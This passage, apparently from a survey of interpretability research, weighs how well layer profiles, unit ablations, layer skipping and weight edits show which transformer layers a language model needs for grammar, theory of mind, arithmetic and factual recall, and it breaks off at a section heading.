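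Researchers can avoid the bias by choosing the layer on one set of data and measuring its score on another. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) did this in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, a study of how language models process first names. They used 100 pairs of names to choose one layer per model and another 100 pairs to measure the effect.

Batra and colleagues developed a way to choose a layer without labels, called the Stable Geometry Index. It gives each layer a score based on the hidden states of a sample of texts:

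$$G_\ell = R_\ell + C_\ell + S_\ell + P_\ell$$

The capacity term $C_\ell$ is high when the hidden states spread over many directions. It is based on the effective rank, which equals $k$ if the states spread equally in $k$ directions and not at all in others. The residual term $R_\ell$ is high when the amounts of spread in these directions, ordered from largest to smallest, don't follow a smooth power law. The stability term $S_\ell$ is high when the smallest spread isn't tiny compared with the largest, and when neighbouring texts differ in many ways. The term $P_\ell$ is higher for layers near a normalised depth of 0.8, where earlier probing studies often found the best results. All the terms are rescaled within each model, and the layer with the highest total is selected.

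Across 383 combinations of encoder model, dataset, readout and probe, choosing the layer with the index improved the score by an average of 1.20 percentage points over always using the last layer. Picking the best layer each time would have gained 3.00 points, so the index recovered 40% of the possible gain. It chose one of the top three layers in 52% of cases, while the last layer was among the top three in 39%. The 40% may slightly understate how well the index works, because the "best" layer is the one with the highest test score, and part of its lead is luck that no method could predict.

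The benefit depends heavily on the readout and the model. The index gained 2.48 points with averaging and 0.58, out of a possible 2.38, with the classification token. For decoder-only models on multiple-choice questions, the gain was only 0.11. The formula has no fitted weights, but Batra and colleagues compared different versions of it on the same 383 cases, so the published version may be slightly overfitted to them. Their main comparison also omits the simple alternative of picking an early layer for averages and a late one for the classification token.

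Instead of choosing a layer, a probe can learn how much weight to give each token and each layer. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, trained such probes to detect toxic prompts and classify emotions. Their simpler version gives each vector $x_i$ a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum:

$$s_i = \tanh(w^\top x_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad v = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$$

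The probe first does this for the tokens within each layer to get one summary per layer, then for the summaries. Training sets the vectors $w$. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy on emotions rose from 69.2% with fixed pooling of tokens and layers to 84.6% with this probe. A larger version with up to 35 million trainable weights reached 87.7%. The three methods ranked in the same order on toxic prompts, both in this model and in two others. Meyoyan and Del Corro attribute the improvement mainly to where the probes read, but the better probes also had many more weights, and the largest can do substantial computation itself.

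Combining layers may not be much better than choosing one well. An earlier method, SentriLlama, cuts the same language model off at a selected layer and trains a classifier there. It scored 95.8% and 95.9% on two sentiment datasets, compared with 95.1% and 94.4% for combining layers with learned weights. On emotions, it scored 82.2%, compared with 84.6% for the learned weights.

The learned weights make a poor layer profile because their formula forces some spread across layers. For toxic prompts, they were spread over layers 17 to 28, and Meyoyan and Del Corro conclude that information about toxicity is distributed across the network. But the scores $s_i$ always lie between −1 and 1, so no weight can be more than about 7.4 times another. With 29 summaries, one for the input and one for each of the 28 layers, no layer can get more than 21% of the total weight, even if it contains all the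 useful information. The same limit applies to tokens, so no token in a 100-token prompt can get more than 7%.

The weights also changed with the probe's answer. For prompts it classified as non-toxic, they were concentrated on the input and the last two layers. The pattern was much the same for toxic prompts it misclassified. The formula doesn't correct for the length of the summary vectors, so if hidden states grow with depth, a late layer can contribute more to the result than an early one with the same weight.

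## Does a high-scoring layer do the work?

When a layer scores high for a task, its activations change with the task. The network may still not need the layer, because later layers may not use the information in those activations or may also get it from elsewhere.

The obvious test is to remove the high-scoring parts and measure the damage. Removing parts at random also does harm, so researchers compare the damage with the effect of removing other parts, and check whether it falls mainly on the task in question. Most of these studies remove units (single entries of the hidden state). (When Hojel and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring positions in an image model, they were testing whether those positions could steer the model, which is a different matter from whether the model needs them.)

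### Removing the top 1%

AlKhamissi and colleagues selected language units by the t-statistic of a contrast. Setting these units to zero harmed language tasks more than zeroing the same number of other units. Two members of that team then took part in a larger study of arithmetic and theory of mind (the ability to reason about what other people believe), Jamaa and colleagues' *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*.

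They tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They selected units with the same contrasts as AlKhamissi and colleagues, using 100 sums of each kind for arithmetic but only ten stories of each kind for theory of mind. They set the top 1% of units to zero and measured the change in accuracy on multiple-choice questions. As controls, they zeroed the bottom 1% and 15 random selections of 1%.

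The top units did not cause a significantly larger drop than the controls on any of the six benchmarks. On MATH, a set of problems in algebra, geometry and other topics, the bottom units did significantly more damage than the top or random ones. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, the units chosen for arithmetic did more damage than those chosen for theory of mind.

The result for the bottom units is less strange than it looks, because Jamaa and colleagues ranked units by their signed t-statistic. The bottom 1% are therefore the units with the most negative values, which have higher average values on easy sums than on hard ones. They may still have a lot to do with sums, since a unit with a t of −8 separates the two kinds of sum as well as a unit with a t of 8. A negative t also doesn't always mean a weaker response to hard sums, because entries of a hidden state can be negative. A unit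 that averages −3 on hard sums and −1 on easy ones has a negative t, even though it is further from zero on the hard ones.

The comparison with random units doesn't have this problem, and it is the more serious challenge to the method. But it doesn't show that the top units are unimportant. Each comparison uses 11 models, or only 5 for the two benchmarks with pictures, so a moderate difference could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The theory-of-mind units may also be partly a random selection, because so few stories were used to pick them.

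This could also explain the odd result across tasks. With 100 sums of each kind, the arithmetic contrast probably picked out units that respond to something real, even if only to the size of the numbers. Removing them could hurt performance on almost any test more than removing a set that is partly noise.

### Larger effects

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the shortage of stories. They started from materials that brain-imaging studies had used to locate theory-of-mind areas, and had GPT-5 write 100 new items for each condition, 1,400 in all. The items covered false beliefs, irony and deceit, economic games, and moral intentions. They used the items to derive eight ways of selecting units, and applied each to 20 language models.

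They ranked units by the size of t, ignoring its sign, and kept only those with a significant difference, up to 1% of the network. The control set was the same number of units with t closest to zero. They tested each model only on datasets where it did better than chance when intact, because a model that is already guessing has no ability that could be impaired.

In a regression that pooled all models and selections, zeroing the selected units lowered accuracy on theory-of-mind tests by 0.25 on the regression's scale. This was 0.06 more than zeroing the control units did, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.11. On tests of implied meaning, such as irony, the drop was 0.30, or 0.07 more than with the controls. So the selected units matter more, but zeroing the control units did about three-quarters as much damage. If the scale is log-odds, as is usual for such regressions, a model with 60%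 accuracy on the theory-of-mind tests would fall to about 54% without the selected units and 55% without the control units.

The average also hides failures. When Tsvilodub and colleagues analysed the eight selections separately, only three beat their controls. The units for irony and deceit, which should matter most for implied meaning, did not.

It is also unclear how specific the damage was. Accuracy on two general language benchmarks did not fall credibly, but the interval for that drop runs from −0.10 to 0.35, which includes drops larger than the one on theory-of-mind tests. A direct comparison between implied meaning and general language was inconclusive. In the models examined further, removing the units also hurt entity tracking, such as remembering which box holds which object, about as much as theory of mind. Stories about false beliefs usually involve objects that move while someone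 is away, so the units found by the contrast may be ones that help keep track of objects.

Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, found a much larger effect. They gave Llama-3-8B unfinished sentences whose next word had to be a noun, a verb, an adjective or an adverb, and identified 5,228 feed-forward neurons (1.1% of the total) that contributed to predicting one category more often than expected. Disabling all of them changed the next word's grammatical category in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with 3.6% when they disabled the same number of random neurons in each layer.

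The changes ranged from 22.3% for nouns to 59.2% for adjectives. Nouns would also change least if a damaged model tended to produce nouns regardless of the sentence. Saki Norouzi and colleagues disabled the neurons for all four categories together and measured only the category of the next word, so the experiment can't distinguish a loss of grammar from a general breakdown.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran a similar test on their grammar units. They chose the units using half of the sentence pairs, then checked on the other half how often a model gave the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, across seven models.

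| Share of units set to zero | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 |

Removing the selected units does more damage than removing random units at every size, but at 5% of the network, random removal does nearly as much. The damage also varies widely by model. At 1%, accuracy fell by 20.91 points in Gemma and 12.72 in Mistral but only 0.76 in DeepSeek, and the average drop without Gemma and Mistral is 3.9 points. Grammar points whose units were more stable between the two halves of the data did not show larger drops, so a more reproducible score is not necessarily a better guide to which units the network depends on.

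### Why the studies disagree

The four studies differ in almost every part of the design.

| Study | Basis for choosing units | Control units | Sign of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaa and colleagues | Signed t, from 10 or 100 inputs of each kind | Random, or lowest t | A wrong letter in a multiple-choice test |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues | Size of t, from 100 items per condition | t closest to zero | The right answer no longer has the highest probability |
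| Saki Norouzi and colleagues | Estimated effect on the predicted word | Random | The next word belongs to another category |
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | t for the size of the activation, from 500 sentence pairs | Random | The incorrect sentence is more probable |

The largest effect comes from the only study that did not choose its units by activation. Saki Norouzi and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method that follows how the output probability changes as a neuron's activation rises from zero to its actual value. The resulting score already estimates how much that probability would change if the neuron were set to zero. The ablation confirms that the estimate works, but it provides little evidence about scores that only record how activations differ between tasks. Random neurons are also a weak control, since most of them have little effect on any given word. A stronger control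 would be neurons with equally large estimated effects but no link to a category.

Among the studies that used contrasts, the effect was clearest when the tasks used to select units and to test them were most alike. Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected and tested units on the same kind of sentence pair. Jamaa and colleagues selected units using addition and subtraction of two numbers, then tested them on algebra and geometry problems. A unit could be essential for adding 143 and 178 but matter little for those problems. Jamaa and colleagues' outcome measure is also less sensitive, because a change in the model's preferences counts only if it changes the letter the model writes, and any damage to the model's ability to follow the answer format adds noise.

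The choice of score can reverse the result for the same models. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) selected neurons for Chinese and for English by multiplying each activation by its gradient, another estimate of its effect on the output. Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but in 12 of them, removing the English neurons did not clearly hurt English more than Chinese. A different measure of importance could change which language showed an effect, and even the direction of the effect. The only conclusion that held up was that most models have some language-specific structure.

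The study also added the two preferences together, and the sum was positive in every model. This is weaker support than it seems, because one preference alone can make the sum positive. If removing the Chinese neurons hurts Chinese by 1.0 more than English, and removing the English neurons hurts both equally, the sum is still 1.0.

### Outliers and the value zero

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, propose that positive results from contrast-selected units may have nothing to do with the task. Some units have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and just rounding these values can ruin a model. They argue that methods based on activation differences tend to pick such outliers. Setting an outlier to zero then gives later layers an input unlike any in training, which makes the model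 worse at everything, including language.

The selection part of the argument is weaker for a t-statistic than for a raw difference, because a t-statistic doesn't depend on the scale of a unit's activations. Kryvosheieva and colleagues' control with random labels is consistent with this. If large activations alone got a unit selected, the same outliers should have been selected in both halves of the data, but the overlap was at chance level. The control can't rule out outliers that respond reliably to a real contrast, though. Their high scores would be valid, but zeroing them could still break the model for unrelated reasons.

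Outliers can also hide a real effect. A unit whose value is very large but similar on both kinds of input could have a t close to zero and end up in Tsvilodub and colleagues' control set. That might be one reason their controls did so much damage.

The objection to using zero is harder to answer. Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their test with a mean instead of zero, and the drop was 7.88 points for selected units and 5.82 for random ones, so most of the difference disappeared. But they describe this mean as a single average over all units in all layers. In five of the seven models it was almost exactly zero, which makes the two tests nearly identical there, so the extra damage from random units probably comes from GPT2-XL and Gemma. For an outlier unit whose value is normally 20, 0.0001 is as abnormal as zero. Replacing each unit's value with that unit's own mean would be a fairer test.

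Hanna and colleagues prefer to patch in the activation from another input, such as "The key on the cabinet" when the model is reading "The keys on the cabinet". The unit then receives a value it actually takes on real input, and the two runs differ mainly in the feature under study.

None of the ablations above tests a single layer. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found most of their units for subject–verb agreement in the final layers and most of their units for ellipsis in the first layers, but they removed each set from the whole network at once. Saki Norouzi and colleagues could predict the next word's category from the neurons they selected with 73% accuracy in the first five layers and 92% in the last five, but they also disabled neurons in all 32 layers at once. Ablating one layer at a time would still give ambiguous results if it zeroed units of the hidden state, because zeroing a unit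 after layer 20 also deletes what the first 19 layers added to it.

### Removing a whole layer

Skipping a layer tests it more directly, since the next layer then receives the hidden state as it was before. It takes a separate evaluation for every layer, so engineers who want to shrink a model often use a cheaper score. They measure the angle between each token's hidden state before and after the layer:

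$$c_i^{(l)} = 1 - \frac{h_i^{(l-1)} \cdot h_i^{(l)}}{\lVert h_i^{(l-1)} \rVert \, \lVert h_i^{(l)} \rVert}$$

Averaging this score over tokens and texts gives a layer profile. A layer that barely changes the hidden state's direction scores near 0, and researchers usually assume the network doesn't need it.

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, compared this score with the accuracy that a model loses when they remove the layer. They define a layer's relevance as

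$$R_l = 1 - \frac{\max(A_{-l} - r,\, 0)}{A - r}$$

where $A$ is the accuracy of the full model, $A_{-l}$ is its accuracy without layer $l$, and $r$ is the accuracy of guessing. If a model scores 70% on four-choice questions and 40% without the layer, the layer's relevance is 1 − 15/45, or 0.67. A negative value means that the model improves without the layer.

Across the 28 middle layers of Pythia, Mistral and OLMo, tested on ten datasets, removing a layer with a higher score tended to reduce accuracy more. But the magnitude of the correlation was only 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo, so the score accounts for about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation in lost accuracy. In the most striking case, removing layer 16 of OLMo reduced accuracy by 66% on average, even though that layer hardly rotates the hidden state.

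Hinostroza and colleagues also report that the score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This measure is strict, because a layer only one place out counts as wrong. A random ranking of 28 layers would be wrong in 96.4% of cases. The researchers regard the error as substantial in 53.6% of cases.

They prove that the mismatch can be arbitrarily large. For any small number $\varepsilon$, there is a transformer with perfect accuracy on a given dataset in which the lowest-scoring layer scores $\varepsilon$, and removing that layer reduces accuracy to zero. The construction relies on later layers amplifying a small change. Suppose a layer changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0.01, 0), and a later layer gives one answer if the second entry is above 0.005 and another if it isn't. The first layer scores only 0.00005, but the answer depends on it. Another layer might then change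 the state to (1, 0.01, 1) and score 0.29, although no later layer uses the third entry.

Lost accuracy is a better measure of how much the network needs a layer, but it is also ambiguous. Removing a layer, like zeroing a unit, gives the next layer an input it never received in training. If removing a single layer lowers accuracy by 66% across ten very different datasets, that layer probably does something that all later processing relies on, and we can learn little about any one task from the loss on its dataset. Removing a layer that creates massive activations, the few enormous values that some models use as constants, would have this effect.

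### Where to edit a fact

A profile from interventions is not always more useful than an observational score like the one in that study, and *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) is the classic counterexample. Meng and colleagues had used causal tracing, which restores hidden states in a damaged run, to find where GPT-style models recall facts. On average the effects were largest in the early to middle feed-forward layers, so they edited weights there to change the models' answers, and the edits worked.

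Hase and colleagues tested whether this holds for individual facts. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly, they drew a tracing profile from the largest effect over all tokens at each layer. Many profiles peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that editing methods usually change. Some peaked at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, for example. They then edited each fact at nine different layers and measured how much the probability of the new, false answer rose, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

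Edits did not work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects, although that would be expected if a fact is easiest to change where it is stored. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

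One reason is that there was little left for tracing to explain. Edits achieved more than 96% of the possible gain on average at every layer tested except the last, so nearly all the variation was between the last layer and the rest. But tracing also added little with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, where success varied more. There the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added most when the editing problem copied the tracing experiment by adding the same noise to the subject of the sentence.

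Hase and colleagues think tracing still shows which hidden states carry a fact during processing, while an edit shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. They also think a strong edit at one layer can override what several other layers contribute. Their experiments cover short factual sentences and two models from before 2023. Later work has tried to test the weights themselves. In 2026, for example, Sun, Zhang and colleagues copied the weights of single components from one model into another.

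### When other layers compensate

Ablation can also miss a layer that matters, because other layers can compensate for its removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one attention layer of a language model can increase another's effect on the answer. Late feed-forward layers lower the score of the leading word in the intact model, and if they lower it less after an ablation, the answer regains some of its lost score. The models were trained without dropout, so this compensation did not develop in response to randomly missing neurons.

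Part of the repair involves no other component. Before the output step, the model divides the final hidden state by its size. If removing a head makes the hidden state 2% smaller, this division makes everything that remains about 2% larger. Suppose the head contributed 1 to the logit of the right answer and the rest of the network contributed 20. Without the head, the logit is 20.4 instead of 20, so rescaling makes up 0.4 of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that this effect offsets about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. The estimate is rough because self-repair varies so much from token to token that the study had to limit each percentage to between 0 and 100.

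*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some apparent repair is already present in the intact model. Suppose head A adds 3 to the right answer's logit, and head B always subtracts a third of whatever A adds. Together they add 2. Without A, B has nothing to subtract, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 3. B is a counterweight following the same rule as before, but it appears to have compensated for part of the loss. Removing B alone from the intact model raises the logit if B is a counterweight and has no effect if B is an idle backup. The study tested this idea on a task of naming the right one of two people, and all seven heads that followed its rule were counterweights.

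The hardest case is full redundancy, where either of two layers can supply the task information and only removing both reveals that the network depends on them. Hinostroza and colleagues found that removing one whole layer could raise or lower the importance of another. With some further training, networks can compensate for much larger removals. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama-3-8B's layers and briefly retrained it, choosing the layers at random worked nearly as well as choosing them carefully.

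### What would justify a causal claim

Suppose a profile for naming capitals peaks at layer 12 of 28. To test whether the model needs this layer for the task, researchers should use different prompts from the ones they used to choose it. The test should replace only what layer 12 adds to the hidden state, so that the contributions of earlier layers stay in place. The replacement should come from a similar prompt for a different task, such as forming past tenses, so that its values are normal for the model.

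They should also repeat the test at every other layer. If layer 5 has a low score but disrupting it does as much damage, the score did not predict which layers matter. When comparing units, the controls should match in more than number. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) does this well. It moved the activations of language neurons to their average in other languages, then moved random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. In SmolLM3-3B, moving the language neurons did about 140 times as much damage to their own language as moving the random ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, moving the random neurons harmed all languages equally, while moving the language neurons harmed other languages less than moving the random ones did.

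If layer 12 is specific to capitals, intervening on it should harm that task but leave past tenses and ordinary text mostly intact. There should also be another intervention that harms past tenses but spares capitals, because otherwise capitals may just be the more fragile task. If intervening on layer 12 has no effect, it makes sense to remove it together with other layers before ruling it out, in case one of them is a backup.

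All this would show that the model needs the layer, but not that the layer is enough. For that, researchers keep only the suspected parts and replace everything else. Hanna and colleagues did so with circuits, the smallest sets of connections between components that reproduce a model's behaviour on a task, and measured their success as

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

where $m$ is the full model's performance, $m_C$ is its performance when only the circuit works normally, and $m_\emptyset$ is its performance when nothing does. They looked for circuits with an $F$ of at least 0.85 for ten tasks in five models. Subject–verb agreement needed only 0.71% of the connections on average, and questions about the colours of objects needed 3%.

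Circuits for different tasks shared few connections, but every circuit included the feed-forward part of every layer. At this level of detail, a task can depend on a very small part of the network and still need every layer.

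## Do networks use all their layers, and does the task change which ones matter?

The circuits that Hanna and colleagues found included part of every layer, but researchers can often delete a whole layer from a language model without changing most of its answers. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) lists nine studies that used different methods and all concluded that language models use their depth inefficiently, because many layers are redundant or change the hidden state only slightly. This section uses layer profiles as evidence on whether a network needs all its layers and whether a harder task or a different kind of task uses more of them.

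### Four stages of inference

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models and also swapped neighbouring layers. The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. But deleting or moving the first layer ruined the predictions, as did swapping the last two layers in Pythia.

Swapping two neighbouring layers tests whether they depend on each other. If the first layer adds $a(x)$ to its input $x$ and the second adds $b(x)$, a hidden state $h$ becomes $h + a(h) + b(h + a(h))$ in the normal order and $h + b(h) + a(h + b(h))$ in the swapped order. The results are the same if neither layer's output depends on what the other adds. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one, so neighbours there seem to depend only slightly on each other.

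Lad and colleagues propose that models process text in four stages. In the first layers (detokenization), attention heads attend mainly to the previous few tokens and join pieces of words and names. From there to about the middle (feature engineering), probes can extract more and more information about the text, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction. From about halfway (prediction ensembling), neurons that raise the probability of particular words become common, peaking at about 85% of the depth. In the last layers (residual sharpening), neurons that lower the probability of particular words outnumber those that raise it. The input, task and answer phases that Luo and colleagues observed during in-context learning fit this outline.

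The stages describe the average over a million tokens of ordinary text, so they don't show when a model performs any particular task. Lad and colleagues also say the boundaries are fuzzy and several stages can overlap. They call the stages universal, but their models come from three families and have at most 6.9 billion parameters. Much of the evidence for the second stage comes from earlier probing and patching studies.

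### What the second half contributes

Csordás, Manning and Potts made more direct measurements in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, mostly on the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. The size of each layer's additions, relative to the length of the hidden state, dropped sharply around the middle of the network and rose again only in the last few layers. Their direction changed at the same depth. In the later part of the first half, the additions tended to point against the existing hidden state, partly erasing it, while in the second half they tended to point the same way, strengthening it.

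They then skipped one layer $s$ at a time and measured how much this changed what each later layer $l$ added:

$$E_{s,l} = \max \frac{\lVert \Delta_l - \bar\Delta_l \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_l \rVert}$$

Here $\Delta_l$ is what layer $l$ normally adds, $\bar\Delta_l$ is what it adds when the model skips layer $s$, and the maximum is over tokens and prompts. Skipping a layer in the first half greatly changed what later layers added, while skipping one in the second half changed it little. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later tokens, skipping one in the second half had almost no effect. But skipping late layers changed the model's prediction for the current token about as much as skipping early ones. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the probabilities of the next word and doesn't compute intermediate results that the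 model can reuse.

Taking the maximum strengthens this conclusion, because a single large effect anywhere would have shown up. But the main results come from only ten arithmetic problems. Part of the decline towards the top is also unavoidable, because a layer can affect later tokens only through attention heads in the layers above it, and layer 79 of 80 has only one layer above it. This can't explain a sharp drop near layer 40, which has 40 layers above it.

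To find out what larger models do with their extra layers, they fitted linear maps that predict the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, from those of the 28-layer 1.5B version. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so the larger model seems to spread similar processing over more, smaller steps. In LLaMA, however, Hendel and colleagues found that the best layer for inserting a task vector had a similar number in networks of different depths.

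### Effective depth

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, define effective depth as the layer where a network switches from building up information to refining its prediction. They locate it in three ways. The first is where the layers' additions, on average, start to point the same way as the hidden state. The second is where the gap (KL divergence) between the logit lens's prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum. The third is where the two predictions' top five words first overlap by more than 30%. The table shows effective depth as a share of all layers for instruction-trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

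| Parameters | Layers | Direction of additions | Gap to final prediction | Overlap of top five words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

By the first measure, the share of layers within the effective depth is about the same at every model size, so larger models have more layers beyond it. Extra training on long written-out reasoning did not raise this share. In the 32-billion-parameter base model, the effective depth by the three measures was layer 46, 57 and 59, compared with 42, 55 and 58 in the version trained to reason. Hu and colleagues suggest that such models reason better by writing more, not by processing each token more deeply.

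Hu and colleagues conclude that language models underuse their depth, but this depends on the measure. In the largest model, 17 of the 64 layers are left for refinement when measured by the direction of what each layer adds, but only three when measured by the overlap of the top five words. They acknowledge that the measures based on the logit lens are somewhat unstable. In one small model, the overlap measure put the start of refinement at layer 1 for school arithmetic and layer 24 for competition mathematics.

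### Do harder problems use more layers?

Most of these models had nearly the same effective depth when completing everyday descriptions, doing school arithmetic and solving competition mathematics problems. Csordás and colleagues also found no increase in effective depth for harder mathematics problems or for questions that required the model to combine more facts. However, both studies averaged over the tokens of an answer, and many tokens in a long answer are easy to predict. If a model used extra layers only at a few difficult tokens, the average might not show it.

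Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, avoided this problem by using questions with one-token answers. Their prompts were family stories containing two to ten relationships, one per sentence. In a short story, John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, and the model has to complete a last sentence with Elizabeth's relationship to Michael. In most small models, the logit lens began to show the right answer at the same layer for short and long stories. In several larger ones, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the answer began to show several layers earlier for short stories.

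The small models answered poorly at every length, so we can learn little from their result about how they use depth. We wouldn't expect a model that can't follow a chain to use more layers for a longer one. Longer chains also make longer stories, so the larger models might use extra layers because of the added text rather than the added steps. After further training on the task, GPT-2 and Pythia models showed clearer signs of adapting their use of depth, especially when the training didn't try to preserve their general language ability. The transformer design therefore doesn't rule out using more layers for harder problems, but ordinary training seems to produce this behaviour only weakly.

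### Protein models

*From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan et al., 2026) repeated many of these measurements on 26 protein models from seven families. Most of the models fill in hidden amino acids. For these, the researchers skipped a layer at some positions and measured the effect at other, hidden positions. In nearly all families, skipping late layers had little effect on later processing, so the pattern doesn't depend on predicting tokens from left to right. The contrast with earlier layers was usually sharper in larger models.

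They also used each layer's output to predict how mutations affect proteins, and compared the predictions with 217 sets of laboratory measurements. In the larger ProGen2 models, the predictions barely improved after the first half of the network. Joeres and colleagues similarly found that the last layer was rarely the best for a probe.

ESM3, which can process a protein's structure as well as its sequence, was an exception. Its predictions stayed about equally good through the first 60% of its layers and improved mainly after that. In those early layers, the hidden states for a protein's sequence and structure were very similar. Siji and colleagues suggest that ESM3 uses these layers to convert both kinds of input into a common form. DPLM2 also processes both but doesn't show the same delay, so handling two kinds of input can't be the whole explanation.

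### The answer depends on the test

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*). When they took the option with the highest probability as each model's answer, only the earliest layers seemed to matter. When the models had to write their answers to the same questions, removing middle and late layers also lowered accuracy substantially.

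Song and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning over several steps needs the whole depth of the network. But writing an answer is also easier to disrupt than ranking four options. If removing a layer causes an error at one token in 100, the model has only a 37% chance of writing 100 tokens without an error. The drop could therefore come from a small chance of error at each token, which adds up even on questions that need no reasoning. One could separate the two explanations by asking the model to write equally long answers to easy questions.

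Which layers mattered also depended on the task. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a description, removing early layers lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, while removing later ones had little effect. On GSM8K, removing certain layers of Qwen3-8B, such as 6, 23 and 35, lowered accuracy sharply, by more than 50 points in the worst cases. Some of this difference may come from the scoring method, because HellaSwag was scored using probabilities and GSM8K using written answers.

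Two of those three layers, 6 and 35, may not be specific to reasoning. Song and colleagues number layers from 0, so these are the seventh and the last of the model's 36 layers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the seventh layer of this model creates its massive activations and that the last two layers cancel them, so removing layer 6 or layer 35 could disrupt almost any task. Massive activations may not fully explain the effect of removing layer 35, since removing just one of its attention heads could also lower the score by about 60 points. But no later layer can use what layer 35 computes, so its heads probably help choose the next token rather than work out a step of the problem.

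These results show why a layer can affect a model's output even if removing it barely changes the score on one test. A layer is unused only if removing it would leave the output unchanged on every input. If a layer raises the probability of the right option from 0.6 to 0.8, the model would still choose that option without it, so removing the layer wouldn't change a multiple-choice score. The test may also leave out the rare inputs for which a layer matters. For example, if a layer is essential for one prompt in 1,000, a test with 500 prompts has a 61% chance of containing none of them. The late layers of Llama 3.1 70B don't count as unused, because they change the predicted probabilities even though later layers make little use of their output.

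### Where is syntax?

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* describes a traditional account in which early layers handle syntax, middle layers meaning and deeper layers complex reasoning. Tenney and colleagues trained probes on BERT, and their results fit this order. In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) edited weights, mainly in the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, and found a different order.

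They add a small correction to each weight matrix $W$ in the attention and feed-forward parts:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are thin matrices of rank $r = 2$, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. If $W$ is 2,000 by 2,000, it has 4 million entries, but $B$ and $A$ together have only 8,000. Training adjusts the entries of $B$ and $A$ to shrink the gap between the log-probabilities of a right and a wrong answer, with a penalty for changing how the model processes ordinary text. A layer's score for the ability is the size of $BA$, summed over the layer's matrices.

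Across 24 abilities, average accuracy on the targeted task fell from 67.5% to 41.6%, while the average score on a general test covering all of them fell only from 0.497 to 0.472. But the edits did not always remove the ability. Fu, Duan and Cai count an answer as correct if the model gives it a higher probability than the wrong one, so a model that had lost the ability should be right about half the time. On arithmetic and dialogue, accuracy fell to 0%, so unless the probabilities were exactly tied, the edited model still distinguished the two answers, giving the wrong one a higher probability.

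The highest-scoring layers were early to middle for basic language tasks, middle to late for complex reasoning and latest for creative tasks. The paper also reports editing out 67 points of English grammar. Word forms peaked in the earliest layers and syntax in later ones, while points involving meaning peaked at many depths. These peaks put syntax deeper than the traditional account does and give no sign that meaning comes after it. However, the paper's conclusion places syntax in the middle layers.

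Both results can be correct, because a probe shows where information is readable, while the size of an edit shows where training could most easily change the model's preference. A model could compute a sentence's structure in early layers and use it to choose between words much later. Fu, Duan and Cai also say that the corrections they find may not be the only ones that work. Results from other methods differ even for word forms, which here include subject–verb agreement. Kryvosheieva and colleagues studied other models, selecting units by their activations, and found most of their agreement units in the final layers.

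### Layers that get in the way

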